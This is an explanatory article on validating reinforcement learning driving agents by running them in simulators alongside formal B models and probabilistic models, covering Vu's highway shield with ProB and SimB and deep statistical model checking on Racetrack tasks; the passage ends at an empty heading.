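# Validating reinforcement learning agents by linking formal models with simulation

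## Learning agents, simulators and formal models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Researchers have trained agents to play Go, turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and drive cars in simulated traffic. A trained agent is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many thousands of adjustable numbers. Nobody can predict its behaviour by inspecting those numbers, so anyone who wants to use the agent where mistakes are serious has to examine it another way.

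One way to validate an agent is to run it in a simulator while a second program follows every step in a formal model, which describes states and permitted steps in a language with exact mathematical meaning. The second program can check each step against stated requirements and forbid actions. In the Düsseldorf doctoral thesis *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, Vu (2025) applied this method to an agent that drives a car on a simulated highway.

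### How an agent learns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward (a number, negative for a penalty) and observes the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. On Vu's highway, the state is the positions and speeds of the agent's own car, called the ego vehicle, and the cars around it. Once per simulated second the agent accelerates, brakes, moves one lane left or right, or carries on as before. By default, the agent receives −1 for a collision, 0.1 for driving in the right-most lane, and a speed reward that rises linearly from 0 at 20 metres per second to 0.5 at 30.

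Training aims at more than the next reward. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected value of a discounted sum:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Vu set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of its full value. The penalty for a collision ten seconds ahead therefore counts as −0.39 in the present decision, which is smaller in size than the 0.5 reward for one second at top speed now. A crash also ends the episode and cuts off all later rewards, but the example illustrates how a learned driver can come to prefer speed.

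Vu trained the agent with the Deep Q-Network (DQN) algorithm, which learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the long-term discounted reward of taking action a in state s. After each step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the training program moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Positions and speeds take far too many values to store these estimates in a table, so a neural network computes Q from the state. Vu's network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, with 65,536 weights between them. During training, the agent takes some actions at random so that it also discovers actions its current estimates undervalue. The share of random actions falls from 100 to 5 per cent over the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps. Once trained, the agent computes Q for all five actions and takes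 the one with the highest value.

All of this raises an average, which can be high even when some runs end badly. Vu's first agent took risks to go faster, and only 45.4 per cent of its 1,000 test runs, each at most 60 seconds long, ended without a crash. A few minutes of watching would reveal a fault that frequent, but rare failures are harder to find. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and after 300,000 training episodes it still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. If a good episode earned 1 point and a fall lost 1,000, the falls would lower the average from 1 to roughly 0.99, and a developer who watched only the average would probably not notice.

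A heavier penalty helps but does not remove the difficulty. As Goodall and colleagues point out, a limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so single runs can still violate the requirement. With discounting, a policy can also reduce its cost by delaying violations far into the future. The problem also occurs in practice. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) found agents on a small driving task that were highly unsafe, although the standard measures of learning performance did not reveal this.

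### What a simulator gives and what it lacks

*Trial without Error* (2017) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents avoid catastrophic actions only if they have already tried them. The first few thousand crashes should therefore happen in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the chosen action, where they hurt nobody. Training in a simulator is also fast. Vu's 20,000 training steps correspond to about five and a half hours of driving but took less than 15 minutes. The same simulator is then used for testing, with as many recorded runs as the budget allows.

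The simulator has no exact statement of correct behaviour. It outputs positions, speeds, a reward and a flag for a crash. If the ego vehicle passes another car with half a metre to spare, no crash occurs and the reward stays high because it has no term for distance. A human observer could object, but a thousand one-minute runs take nearly 17 hours to watch, and two observers may well disagree. Even a plain rule such as "do not accelerate with less than 40 metres to the car in front" doesn't specify whether the distance runs from bumper to bumper or from centre to centre. Vu had to settle this to write the rule down. Positions in his model refer to the centres of cars that are 5 metres long, so a gap of 40 metres between bumpers appears in the formula as 45.

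### A first formal model

Vu wrote his models in B, a language that builds on set theory and first-order logic. A B model takes the form of a machine, and one of his smallest describes a coin toss:

```
MACHINE CoinToss
SETS Side = {Heads, Tails, None}     // None: no toss so far
VARIABLES lastToss                   // the state of the machine
INVARIANT lastToss ∈ Side            // must hold in every state
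INITIALISATION lastToss := None      // where the machine starts
OPERATIONS
  toss = lastToss :∈ {Heads, Tails}  // either side may come up
END
```

The variables make up the state. The invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the machine can reach, and an operation is a named step that changes the state. The symbol `:∈` means "becomes some element of", so after a toss the variable holds either Heads or Tails. This choice is non-deterministic, meaning that the machine allows both results and assigns no probability to either. The model therefore fits a fair coin, a coin that shows heads 99 times in 100, and a coin that strictly alternates. To simulate a fair coin, Vu leaves the B language unchanged and puts the probabilities (0.5 each) and the timing (one toss every 500 milliseconds) in a separate file for SimB, his simulator for formal models.

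Most operations also have a guard, a condition that the current state must meet for the operation to take place. The coin example has none. For the highway, Vu gives a simplified operation FASTER with the guard "velocity is at most 30" and the effect "the new velocity is greater than the old one". The operation does not specify how much faster the car becomes. Modellers often omit such details deliberately, since they may not know exactly what the engine or the simulator will do.

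A model checker, such as the ProB tool on which SimB runs, can examine a model of this kind without the agent. It starts in the initial state, carries out every operation whose guard holds, repeats this in each new state, and tests the invariant as it goes. The coin machine has three reachable states and passes at once. If someone adds the invariant "velocity is at most 30" to the machine with FASTER, the checker will report a violation after a single step, because the guard still holds at exactly 30 and every permitted result lies above 30. The checker can also report deadlocks, which are states in which no guard holds and so no operation can run. With FASTER as its only operation, the machine would deadlock as soon as the velocity passed 30.

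### Adding probabilities

The B machine records what can happen. To calculate how often something happens, researchers use a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical picture of an environment in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a non-empty set of actions for each state, and a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the earlier history drops out of the calculation. Here is a toy version of the highway with three states and invented probabilities:

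| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | keep speed | clear road (1) |
| Clear road | accelerate | clear road (0.7), close behind a car (0.3) |
| Close behind a car | brake | clear road (1) |
| Close behind a car | accelerate | clear road (0.9), crash (0.1) |
| Crash | wait | crash (1) |

A policy fixes the choices in the table and so turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities of moving between them but no actions. Under the policy that always accelerates, an agent starting on a clear road crashes within two steps with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and eventually crashes with probability 1. Let m be the expected number of steps to the crash from a clear road and n the expected number from close behind a car. Then m = 1 + 0.7m + 0.3n and n = 1 + 0.9m, which gives m ≈ 43. A policy that accelerates on a clear road but brakes when close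 turns the same MDP into a different chain, in which the crash state cannot be reached.

### Validation and verification, safety and liveness

Vu uses "validation" to mean checking whether a system meets its stakeholders' needs, and "verification" to mean checking whether its developers built it correctly. The 40-metre rule needs both. A model checker or a mathematical proof might verify that the model never permits acceleration with a smaller gap, but validation is needed to judge whether 40 metres is enough at 30 metres per second behind a driver who brakes hard. Simulation and the replay of recorded runs are validation methods. Model checking and proof are verification methods, though Vu also uses them for validation when they test a stakeholder's requirement. His work on the agent itself is mostly validation, and he describes extensive verification as still to be done.

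The properties fall into two classes, and the class determines what a simulated run can prove. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Goodall and colleagues use a small Pac-Man game in which never meeting the ghost is a safety property and eventually eating the food is a liveness property. They define safety exactly, using the bad prefix, a finite beginning of a run that no continuation can repair. Every violation of a safety property contains one. Meeting the ghost completes a bad prefix, so one recorded run in which it happens is enough to refute the safety property. No finite run without food can refute the liveness property, because Pac-Man might still eat the food in the next step. Engineers often avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "Eats the food within 60 steps" is a safety property by the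 same definition, since 60 steps without food form a bad prefix.

The two classes also differ in whether results carry over from a model to the agent. Vu intends his highway model as an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the agent and its environment can do and possibly more. If no behaviour of such a model includes a collision, the agent cannot collide. Vu rightly makes no such claim for liveness, since the model may contain a path to the goal that the agent never takes.

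### Why exhaustive checks and proofs about the network fall short

Checking every state without simulation works for the coin but not for traffic, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. If we describe each car by its position and speed, both along and across the road, and round each of these four numbers to one of 100 values, one car has 100 million states and five cars have 10⁴⁰. Vu's model uses real numbers without rounding and permits any new position for every car after an action, so a checker that lists states one by one would never finish.

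Probabilistic model checking calculates exact probabilities for an MDP. Gros and colleagues explain that it has the same weakness, since its algorithms need the full state space. According to Goodall and colleagues, solving MDPs with a cost limit exactly by linear programming becomes intractable somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states. Methods that sample runs avoid this problem, but their results are not certain.

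Another route is to prove something about the neural network directly. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot in front of an obstacle, whose network computes a score for each of going forward, left and right. A verifier takes a small range around the sensor readings, to allow for noise, and tries to prove that "forward" never has the highest score within that range. These methods are the most mature tools for trained policies, and they provide guarantees. However, the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

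The more serious limitation is that such a proof covers one decision and leaves out the environment. An agent's actions determine which states it meets next, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run. In the toy highway, accelerating on a clear road never causes a crash in that step, so a check of that decision alone would find nothing wrong, yet it leads to the state in which the next acceleration may be fatal. Proofs over many steps exist, but they require a model of the environment, and their estimates of which states the agent can reach become more conservative as the horizon grows. Testing shows what the agent does over whole runs, but it cannot rule out failures that did not occur in any of them.

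Running the agent in a simulator while monitoring it with a formal model combines some of the strengths of both methods. The case for this depends on how one can connect a neural network, which computes with numbers, to a model made of states, operations and guards. It also depends on which properties one can then check, and with what certainty, and on how one can tell whether a failed run is due to a weakness in the agent, its reward, the safety rules or the model itself.

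## How a running agent is connected to a formal model

In 2024 Vu, with Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel, published a way to connect a neural network to a B model without modelling the network itself. The trained agent makes the decisions. The B model has one operation for each of the agent's five actions and a set of variables for the cars on the road. After every decision, a program copies the new traffic situation into those variables. The model stays short enough for a person to read, however large the network is. A developer can also swap in another agent with the same actions without changing the model.

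ProB, the tool that executes the model, can animate a model as well as model-check it. During animation, it holds one current state, evaluates the guards in that state, and carries out an operation when a user or another program selects one. The highway's 10⁴⁰ states rule out an exhaustive check, but animation deals only with the states that a run visits, which number about 60 in a one-minute run.

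### The highway simulator

Edouard Leurent released the highway environment in 2018 as open software for training driving agents. The road has four lanes by default and three in Vu's experiments. The agent chooses among five actions, called IDLE, LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER and SLOWER. According to Farama's *Actions*, a page of the simulator's documentation, each action changes a target lane or a target speed, and lower-level controllers then steer and accelerate towards the target. In Vu's first experiments the target speeds were 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so an agent travelling at 20 could choose FASTER to raise its target to 25.

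In Farama's default configuration, the agent makes a decision every second, and the simulator moves the cars 15 times between decisions. Vu trained his agents on a faster variant. According to Holten's bachelor's thesis from the same university, *Validierung von Reinforcement-Learning-Agenten mittels Trace-Analyse* (2023), this variant runs about 15 times as fast because it simulates fewer cars, uses coarser time steps and checks only the ego vehicle for collisions.

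If the agent picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, the simulator treats it as IDLE, which matters for the formal model. For example, a car in the left-most lane cannot move further left, and a car at its top target speed cannot go faster.

### Translating between the network and the model

The agent observes a table with one row for the ego vehicle and one for each of the four nearest cars. Each row contains a flag for whether the car exists, and its position and speed along and across the road. The simulator scales these numbers down because networks learn better from small values. To recover metres and metres per second, Holten multiplied the position along the road by 200 and the speeds by 80, so a position of 0.15 means a car 30 metres ahead. When fewer than four other cars are near, the empty rows contain zeros.

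The B model stores the same information in a set of present vehicles and several functions, which work like lookup tables. `VehiclesX` gives each vehicle's position along the road, `VehiclesY` its position across the road, and `VehiclesVx` its forward speed. Other variables record the reward, whether there was a crash, and accelerations, which the program computes from two successive observations.

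A developer must write the translation between the two formats. *SimB*, the documentation of the simulator that Vu built on top of ProB, shows how to do this in Python. The network's actions are numbered from 0 to 4, so a short list maps 0 to LANE_LEFT, 1 to IDLE and so on. For each B variable, a small function takes numbers from the observation, rescales them and writes them in B notation. The code generator B2Program can produce the communication code and empty templates for these functions, but the developer fills in the templates by hand.

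A mistake in these few lines makes the model in ProB differ from the simulated road. If someone forgot the factor of 200, a car 150 metres ahead would be 0.75 metres ahead in the model, and the rule against accelerating close behind another car would apply at any distance.

### One decision, step by step

Vu divides the exchange between the agent, the simulator and ProB into seven steps, which repeat every simulated second:

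1. The agent's program observes the road and passes the observation to ProB, together with the last action.
2. ProB updates the state of the B model to match the observation and checks that the last action had an effect the model permits.
3. ProB evaluates the guards of all five operations in the new state.
4. ProB returns the list of enabled operations, which are those whose guards hold.
5. The agent picks the action on this list with the highest estimated long-term reward.
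6. The simulator carries out the action.
7. The traffic moves on, and the simulator computes the reward.

The network does not change and still computes a value Q for all five actions in step 5, but the program around it ignores the values of the disabled ones. This makes the formal model a shield, a component that keeps unsafe actions from being carried out. The developer can also switch the guards off, in which case ProB only records and checks what happens. Vu tested his agents with and without the guards.

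ProB and the agent's program exchange five messages per decision. ProB sends the list of enabled operations. The agent's program replies with the name of the chosen operation, the time until it takes place, the state of the road afterwards (written as a B formula), and a flag that indicates whether the run has ended. ProB then carries out the operation and requires it to produce exactly this state. If the operation cannot lead to that state, the reported state does not match the model.

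### The FASTER operation

All five operations have the same form:

operation = PRE guard THEN state change END

To write the state change, the modeller can use the `:∈` of the coin machine, assign a fixed value with `:=`, or allow any value that satisfies a condition with `:|`. Here is Vu's operation for accelerating, with the guard put partly into words and some of the variables left out:

```
FASTER =
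PRE                                   // when is it allowed?
  no present vehicle v other than EgoVehicle has
     0 < VehiclesX(v) < 45 and -3.5 < VehiclesY(v) < 3.5
THEN                                  // what may happen?
  Crash :∈ BOOL ||
  VehiclesX :∈ Vehicles → R ||
  VehiclesVx :| (VehiclesVx ∈ Vehicles → R ∧
     (Crash = FALSE ⇒
      VehiclesVx(EgoVehicle) ≥ VehiclesVx'(EgoVehicle) - 0.05)) ||
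  ...
END
```

The guard requires that no other car has its centre between 0 and 45 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's centre and less than 3.5 metres to either side. This is the 40-metre rule, measured between centres. A car whose centre is 43 metres ahead leaves a gap of 38 metres, so ProB disables FASTER. The sideways limit determines which cars count as being in front. Lanes are 4 metres wide, so when the ego vehicle is in the middle of its lane, a car in the middle of the next lane is 4 metres away and does not count. It counts once it has moved more than half a metre towards the ego vehicle's lane.

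The second half of the operation describes the possible results, and the symbol `||` means that all the changes happen at once. Most of the changes are unrestricted, so there may or may not be a crash, and every car may end up at any position. The only real restriction is that, if there is no crash, the ego vehicle's new speed must be at least its old speed minus 0.05 metres per second. (The prime marks the old value here, although many mathematical texts use it for the new one.) A drop from 25.00 to 24.96 passes, but a drop to 24.90 does not. Vu applies the same tolerance to the acceleration, but because the observations are one second apart, this is the same test.

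In the model, FASTER need not increase the car's speed, because at top speed the simulator treats FASTER as IDLE and the speed stays the same. A model that required a strict increase would report an error there even though the simulator was working as documented. The exception for crashes is also necessary, since a collision can change the speed abruptly.

### Rules for all five actions

Vu wrote the guards by hand. In words, they are:

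| Action | ProB disables the action if ... |
|---|---|
| FASTER | the car in front is less than 40 m away |
| IDLE | the car in front is less than 30 m away |
| LANE_LEFT | a car further left is within 10 m ahead or behind, or 10–30 m ahead and slower, or 10–20 m behind and faster |
| LANE_RIGHT | the same holds for a car further right |
| SLOWER | the car in front is less than 10 m away and at least one lane change is enabled |

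Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane, 25 metres behind another car. A faster car is approaching from 15 metres behind in the left lane, and the right lane is empty. The rules disable FASTER, IDLE and LANE_LEFT, which leaves LANE_RIGHT and SLOWER. If the network's values are 6.2 for FASTER, 6.0 for IDLE, 5.9 for LANE_LEFT, 5.5 for LANE_RIGHT and 5.1 for SLOWER, the agent would accelerate without the shield but move right with it.

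The rule for SLOWER is meant to make the agent swerve instead of braking when the car in front is very close and there is room to change lanes. Because the rule disables SLOWER only when a lane change is enabled, the list of enabled operations always contains a lane change or SLOWER. Without this condition, the agent could have no permitted action while its car is still moving.

An enabled action is therefore one that the rules permit, but it may still end in a crash. With cars on both sides and another five metres ahead, the rules permit SLOWER because they permit no other action. At 20 metres per second, the lowest target speed in these experiments, SLOWER does not slow the car down, because the simulator treats it as IDLE. This weakness caused almost all the remaining collisions when Vu ran his more cautious agent with the shield.

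Comparing the table with the simulator's documentation suggests another gap. The rule for LANE_RIGHT never disables it in the right-most lane, because no car can be further right, but the simulator treats LANE_RIGHT as IDLE there. An agent 25 metres behind another car could therefore choose LANE_RIGHT and in effect perform IDLE, which the rules forbid at that distance. To prevent this, the B model would need a separate condition for the edge of the road, and Vu's table lists none.

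The fixed distances are also crude. Forty metres is ample behind a car travelling at the same speed but may be too little behind a stationary one. Vu does not claim his rules are the best possible, and Leuschel later wrote a version with distances that depend on the cars' speeds.

### Two checks in every step

This arrangement gives the developer two separate checks. The first uses the guard to test whether the agent was allowed to take an action. When an unshielded agent fails this check, the developer learns what the agent did, for example that it accelerated while 38 metres behind another car. The developer may conclude that the agent needs better training or that the rule is too strict.

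The second check uses the state change to test whether the model permits the resulting state of the road. A failure here is usually unrelated to the quality of the agent's decisions. Suppose the developer swaps the numbers for FASTER and SLOWER in the translation list. When the network chooses to brake, the simulator brakes, but ProB receives the name FASTER with a speed that has dropped from 25 to 21. No permitted result of FASTER matches this, so the check exposes the mistake in the first few seconds of simulation. The model can also be at fault, for example if the modeller required FASTER to always increase the speed. A mismatch shows only that the program and the model are inconsistent, so the developer has to decide which is wrong.

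The second check can detect more errors when the model restricts the results more tightly. FASTER allows the cars' positions to take any values, so the check would miss a forgotten scaling factor of 200. Vu found that no agent in his tests accelerated or braked by more than 5 metres per second squared, the simulator's default limit, so the modeller could also make FASTER require that the speed rises by at most 5 metres per second. A similar condition could link each car's new position to its old position and speed, which would expose the wrong scale. Each added restriction risks false alarms, because a rule that is slightly too tight will reject harmless steps.

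### How SimB schedules events

SimB takes timing and probabilities from a separate file made up of entries called activations. One type of activation specifies an operation, a delay in milliseconds and the activations that follow it. The other type chooses randomly between activations according to given weights.

The ProB documentation illustrates this with a traffic light for cars and pedestrians. At the start of each cycle, SimB chooses the cars with a weight of 0.8 and the pedestrians with a weight of 0.2. In a cycle for cars, their light turns red-yellow after 5 seconds, green after another half second, yellow after another 5 seconds, and red after a final half second, for a total of 11 seconds. In a cycle for pedestrians, their light turns green after 5 seconds and red after another 5. Pedestrians therefore have a green light about 9 per cent of the time, because an average cycle lasts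 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8 seconds and includes 0.2 × 5 = 1 second of green for them. For more complicated models, nobody can calculate such figures by hand, and SimB estimates them from many simulated runs.

To run a simulation, SimB keeps a table of waiting activations and the time left for each. It moves the clock forward by the smallest remaining time, subtracts that time from every entry, and has ProB execute the operations that are now due, in order of priority. Each executed operation adds its follow-up activations to the table. Several activations can wait at once, so independent processes run side by side without delaying each other. In Vu's example, one clock ticks every 1,000 milliseconds and another every 300, so SimB executes their operations at 300, 600, 900, 1,000 and 1,200 milliseconds, and so on.

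If an operation is disabled when it is due to run, SimB skips it by default without an error message. The modeller can set an option in the file to report the problem. Anyone using the state changes as a check needs such a report, since a skipped step is easy to overlook among thousands.

When an agent drives the simulation, the user loads a Python program instead of the file, and SimB turns each of the agent's decisions into an activation. The agent's second message contains the name of the operation, the third the delay (one second on the highway), and the fourth the values the variables must take. The modeller no longer writes probabilities, and the randomness comes from the highway simulator, which places different cars on the road in every run. SimB still keeps the time, records the traces and computes statistics over many runs. It can do this faster than real time because it doesn't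 have to wait for the delays to pass.

The modeller therefore has fewer numbers to invent, but the results apply only to one agent in one simulated world. To find out what happens when other drivers brake harder, the developer has to change the highway simulator and run everything again, whereas changing a single weight might be enough in an ordinary SimB file.

### Two earlier arrangements

Before this live connection existed, researchers had used SimB with learned components in two simpler ways. In a project on a train with image recognition, the modellers left out the network and wrote its errors into the SimB file as probabilities. They might, for instance, give the camera system a 2 per cent chance of missing an obstacle. This is useful early in a project, when the network may not exist yet, and it lets the modellers ask how good the network would have to be for the whole train to be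 safe enough.

Its weakness is that the results depend entirely on the chosen numbers. Even a correct average error rate can be misleading if the errors are not independent. If a network misses 2 per cent of obstacles independently in each image, it will miss the same obstacle in three images in a row about 8 times in a million. But if fog causes the misses, the network may well miss the obstacle in every image until the train hits it. A real network in the loop makes its own errors, including clustered ones, if the simulator produces the conditions that cause them.

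Holten instead checked runs after they had been recorded. He trained agents on the highway, had each drive 1,000 episodes of up to 30 seconds, and wrote the action name, time and observed values for every step to a file in SimB's format. SimB then replayed the files in an abstract B model and tested properties such as a minimum speed of 10 metres per second or a distance of 10 metres to other cars. Holten did not have to model traffic behaviour, because the recordings already contained it. To test a new property, he only had to write a new formula.

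The recordings showed behaviour that could not be seen in the average rewards. One of Holten's agents, trained with the Proximal Policy Optimization algorithm, reached an average reward of about 21, close to the 23 of his DQN agent. It crashed in only about 2.5 per cent of its runs, against almost 16 per cent for the DQN agent, because in some episodes it did nothing but brake. Holten trained a replacement for twice as long, and it crashed in 46 per cent of its runs. Some properties took up to an hour to check.

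A recording shows only what the agent did, however. Suppose a recorded agent changes to the left lane and crashes two seconds later. By replaying the trace, the developer can find out that a guard would have forbidden the lane change, but not what the agent would have done instead. Braking, for example, might have led to a different crash. To find out, someone has to run the agent again with the guard in force. Vu's live connection makes this possible and keeps the advantages of recordings, since SimB can save the trace of every run. The project page, HHU STUPS Group's *Highway Environment B Model*, has four such scenarios to step through, including a collision after a move to the left.

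### When a proof about the model covers the agent

So far the model has served to examine one run at a time. Vu also hopes to prove properties of the model and transfer them to the agent, which would cover runs that nobody has simulated. The argument is short. Let A be the set of all runs that the agent and its environment can produce, let M be the set of all runs that the model permits, and let Bad be the set of runs that violate a given safety property. If the model is an over-approximation, then

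A ⊆ M

and if a proof shows that M contains no run from Bad, then A contains none either. The network never appears in the argument, so its size makes no difference.

The proof covers every run of the agent only if A is a subset of M. The shield enforces this for the guards, because the agent can only choose from the list of enabled operations. Nothing enforces it for the state changes, because the simulator computes how the traffic moves whether or not the model allows it. The second check provides evidence that the model allows these changes. If ProB accepts every step in 1,000 one-minute runs, the model has passed up to 60,000 tests. But a later run could still contain a step outside the model, and the proof would not apply to that run.

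Liveness properties do not carry over in the same way. For example, the property that the ego vehicle eventually reaches the right-most lane is false in the model, because the model permits a run in which the agent chooses IDLE forever on a clear road. Modellers often add a fairness assumption, which requires that an operation that is enabled again and again eventually takes place. They may then be able to prove the property. But the network is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption, as it may rank IDLE above LANE_RIGHT every time.

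If a liveness property holds in every infinite run of M without extra assumptions, it also holds in every infinite run of A. This rarely helps in practice, because an over-approximation adds behaviour that the real system does not have, usually including runs that never reach the goal.

Even for safety, the present highway model is too permissive to prove the most important property, that the ego vehicle never crashes. FASTER allows `Crash` to become true whatever the positions of the cars, so a crash may follow any crash-free state. ProB could produce a counterexample as soon as it carried out that operation. The modeller would first have to restrict the movements of the cars. In future work, Vu and his co-authors plan to collect variable ranges that simulation has confirmed and use them as assumptions, both in proofs and to reduce the number of states for model checking.

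For example, such a proof might assume that the ego vehicle never exceeds 30 metres per second and that the car in front never moves backwards. The ego vehicle would then cover at most 30 metres in the one second before its next decision. Because the rules permit IDLE only with a gap of at least 30 metres, it could not hit the car in front in that time, even if that car stopped dead. However, the speed assumption is false for Vu's less cautious agent, which drove slightly faster than 30 metres per second in about 5 per cent of its unshielded runs. For that agent, the modeller would have to raise the speed limit in the model and increase the gap to match.

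The calculation also covers only a single second. A proof for whole runs must show that after every permitted action there is again a permitted action that avoids a crash. No such proof can succeed until the hand-written rules are improved, because the more cautious agent still crashed in 2.6 per cent of its shielded runs. Those crashes belong to A, so any model that over-approximates A must contain them too.

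## Putting the agent inside a formal probabilistic model

Vu's B model accompanies a third-party highway simulator. The model contains no probabilities, so it cannot generate realistic traffic by itself. A Markov decision process can generate such traffic, so a developer who has one can run the agent inside the formal model without an outside simulator. A tool passes the current state to the agent's network, takes the action the network returns, and draws the next state from the model's probabilities.

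As in the toy highway, a policy π turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Its probabilities are

P_π(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

Researchers call this the induced Markov chain. The network affects the formula only through the action π(s), which must depend on the current state alone. An agent that also remembers earlier observations fits only if the modeller adds its memory to the state.

### A crash probability worked out by hand

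Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall. Its state is (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in cells and v is the speed in cells per step. In each step the driver brakes, keeps the speed or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1. The car then moves v cells. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the action fails and the speed stays the same. The car starts at (4, 2), and it crashes if d reaches 0 before it stops.

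A policy that always brakes induces this chain:

| State | Braking works (0.8) | Braking fails (0.2) | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | stopped | crash | 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | stopped | (1, 1) | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| (3, 1) | stopped | (2, 1) | 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | crash | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36 |
| (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.8 × 0.008 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.0784 |

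Each entry in the last column is the average of the crash probabilities of the next states, weighted by how likely those states are. If x(s) is the crash probability from state s, then x is 1 for a crash, 0 for a stopped car, and otherwise

x(s) = Σ P_π(s′ | s) · x(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In a chain with loops, the states depend on one another and nobody can fill in the table row by row. A model checker then solves all the equations together.

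A driver who keeps the speed for one step and then brakes is certain to move from (4, 2) to (2, 2), and so crashes with probability 0.36. To judge this driver, we compare that figure with the lowest crash probability any driver could achieve. A model checker computes this minimum by taking, in each state, the action that gives the lowest crash probability instead of the action the policy would choose. Here that action is always to brake, and the minimum is 0.0784. The slippery road therefore accounts for 0.0784 of the 0.36, and the late braking for the remaining 0.2816. If actions fail half the time, even the best driver crashes with probability 0.4375.

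### The Racetrack models

The example is a one-dimensional version of Racetrack, the driving task on which Gros and colleagues found their unsafe agents. In the full two-dimensional task, a vehicle starts on a line with velocity 0 and has to reach a goal line quickly without hitting a wall. Each of its nine actions changes the horizontal and the vertical velocity by −1, 0 or +1. In the noisy version, an action fails with a fixed probability and leaves the velocity unchanged. This probability was 20 per cent in most of the group's experiments.

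A state consists of the agent's position and velocity, one flag for a crash and one for reaching the goal. Each combination of a map and a noise level gives a different MDP, so the researchers could create a family of models from one description. They used Barto-small, Barto-big (30 by 33 cells) and Ring, three maps common in planning research. There is no other traffic, and the agent always knows its exact position, so the task is much simpler than real driving.

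The networks had 15 inputs, including the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The researchers trained them by deep Q-learning, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash. With heavier penalties the agents learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with lighter ones they learned to crash quickly. The reward was thus a compromise that made learning work, whereas the researchers wanted to know the probability of reaching the goal without a crash.

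### Deep statistical model checking

Gros and colleagues developed deep statistical model checking (DSMC) to measure this probability, first presenting it in 2020 and publishing an extended version in 2022. DSMC uses the Modest Toolset, a collection of programs for analysing probabilistic models. The program modes simulates a model many times and computes statistics, while mcsta calculates exact probabilities for the best possible policy.

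Before this work, modes usually settled open choices at random, which is useless on a racetrack because a random driver almost never reaches the goal. The researchers added an option named Oracle, which lets an outside procedure decide. A check then proceeds as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a starting state, such as a cell of the map with velocity 0, and a property, such as "reaches the goal without a crash".
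2. modes passes the state to the network, which returns an action.
3. modes draws at random whether the action takes effect, and computes the next state.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the run has decided the property or has lasted 10,000 steps.
5. modes runs more simulations until the share of successful runs is precise enough. The researchers required that the estimate be off by more than 0.01 with a probability below 5 per cent.

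In this procedure, modes treats the network as a black box. It reads the weights from a file and evaluates the network, which takes 1 to 4 milliseconds per decision, but it never analyses the weights. A random forest or any other decision program could replace the network.

A network can also return an action that the MDP does not allow in the current state. When this happens, Gros and colleagues send the run to an extra state that it can never leave, so it counts as not reaching the goal. They considered taking the best permitted action instead, as Vu's shield does, but rejected this because they wanted the test to expose bad decisions.

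### What the heat maps revealed

The researchers repeated the check for every cell of a map and coloured each cell by the result. On Barto-small, the best network's crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells, but higher in the left turn before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring, the crash probability was above 0.5 over large parts of the track.

They then tested a network from Barto-big on a more slippery road, where actions failed half the time instead of a fifth of the time, and compared it with the optimal policy, calculated by mcsta. The network came close to the optimum only near the goal line. Even the optimal policy could not always reach the goal, so an analyst who saw only the network's failures would have blamed it for some that no policy could have avoided.

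More training did not always help. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes on Barto-big, the average reward and the overall probability of reaching the goal rose slightly, but in an area near the start this probability fell below 0.25. On Ring, an agent that began every training episode on the starting line never learned to drive the upper part of the track, because it had happened to reach the goal by the lower route first and then kept to it. Training from random cells fixed this. CPEC's project page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, suggests using the heat maps to look for such preferences between equivalent routes.

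In each of these comparisons the researchers looked at single networks, and two training runs with the same settings can produce different drivers. The maps therefore show that such faults occur and that DSMC finds them, but not how common the faults are.

The computing time for a check depends more on the agent than on the map. The group divided every cell of Barto-big into up to 25 smaller ones, giving the MDP almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed for each starting cell hardly changed, and the time per cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map. Untrained networks, which nearly always crash, and good ones, which nearly always reach the goal, needed few runs. Half-trained networks needed the most because their results varied most. A simple hand-written driving rule also needed more runs than the trained networks because its driving was riskier. Heat maps of large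 tracks still take a lot of computing because they have so many cells, and the whole scalability study used 158,377 hours, or about 18 years on a single machine.

### Checks during training

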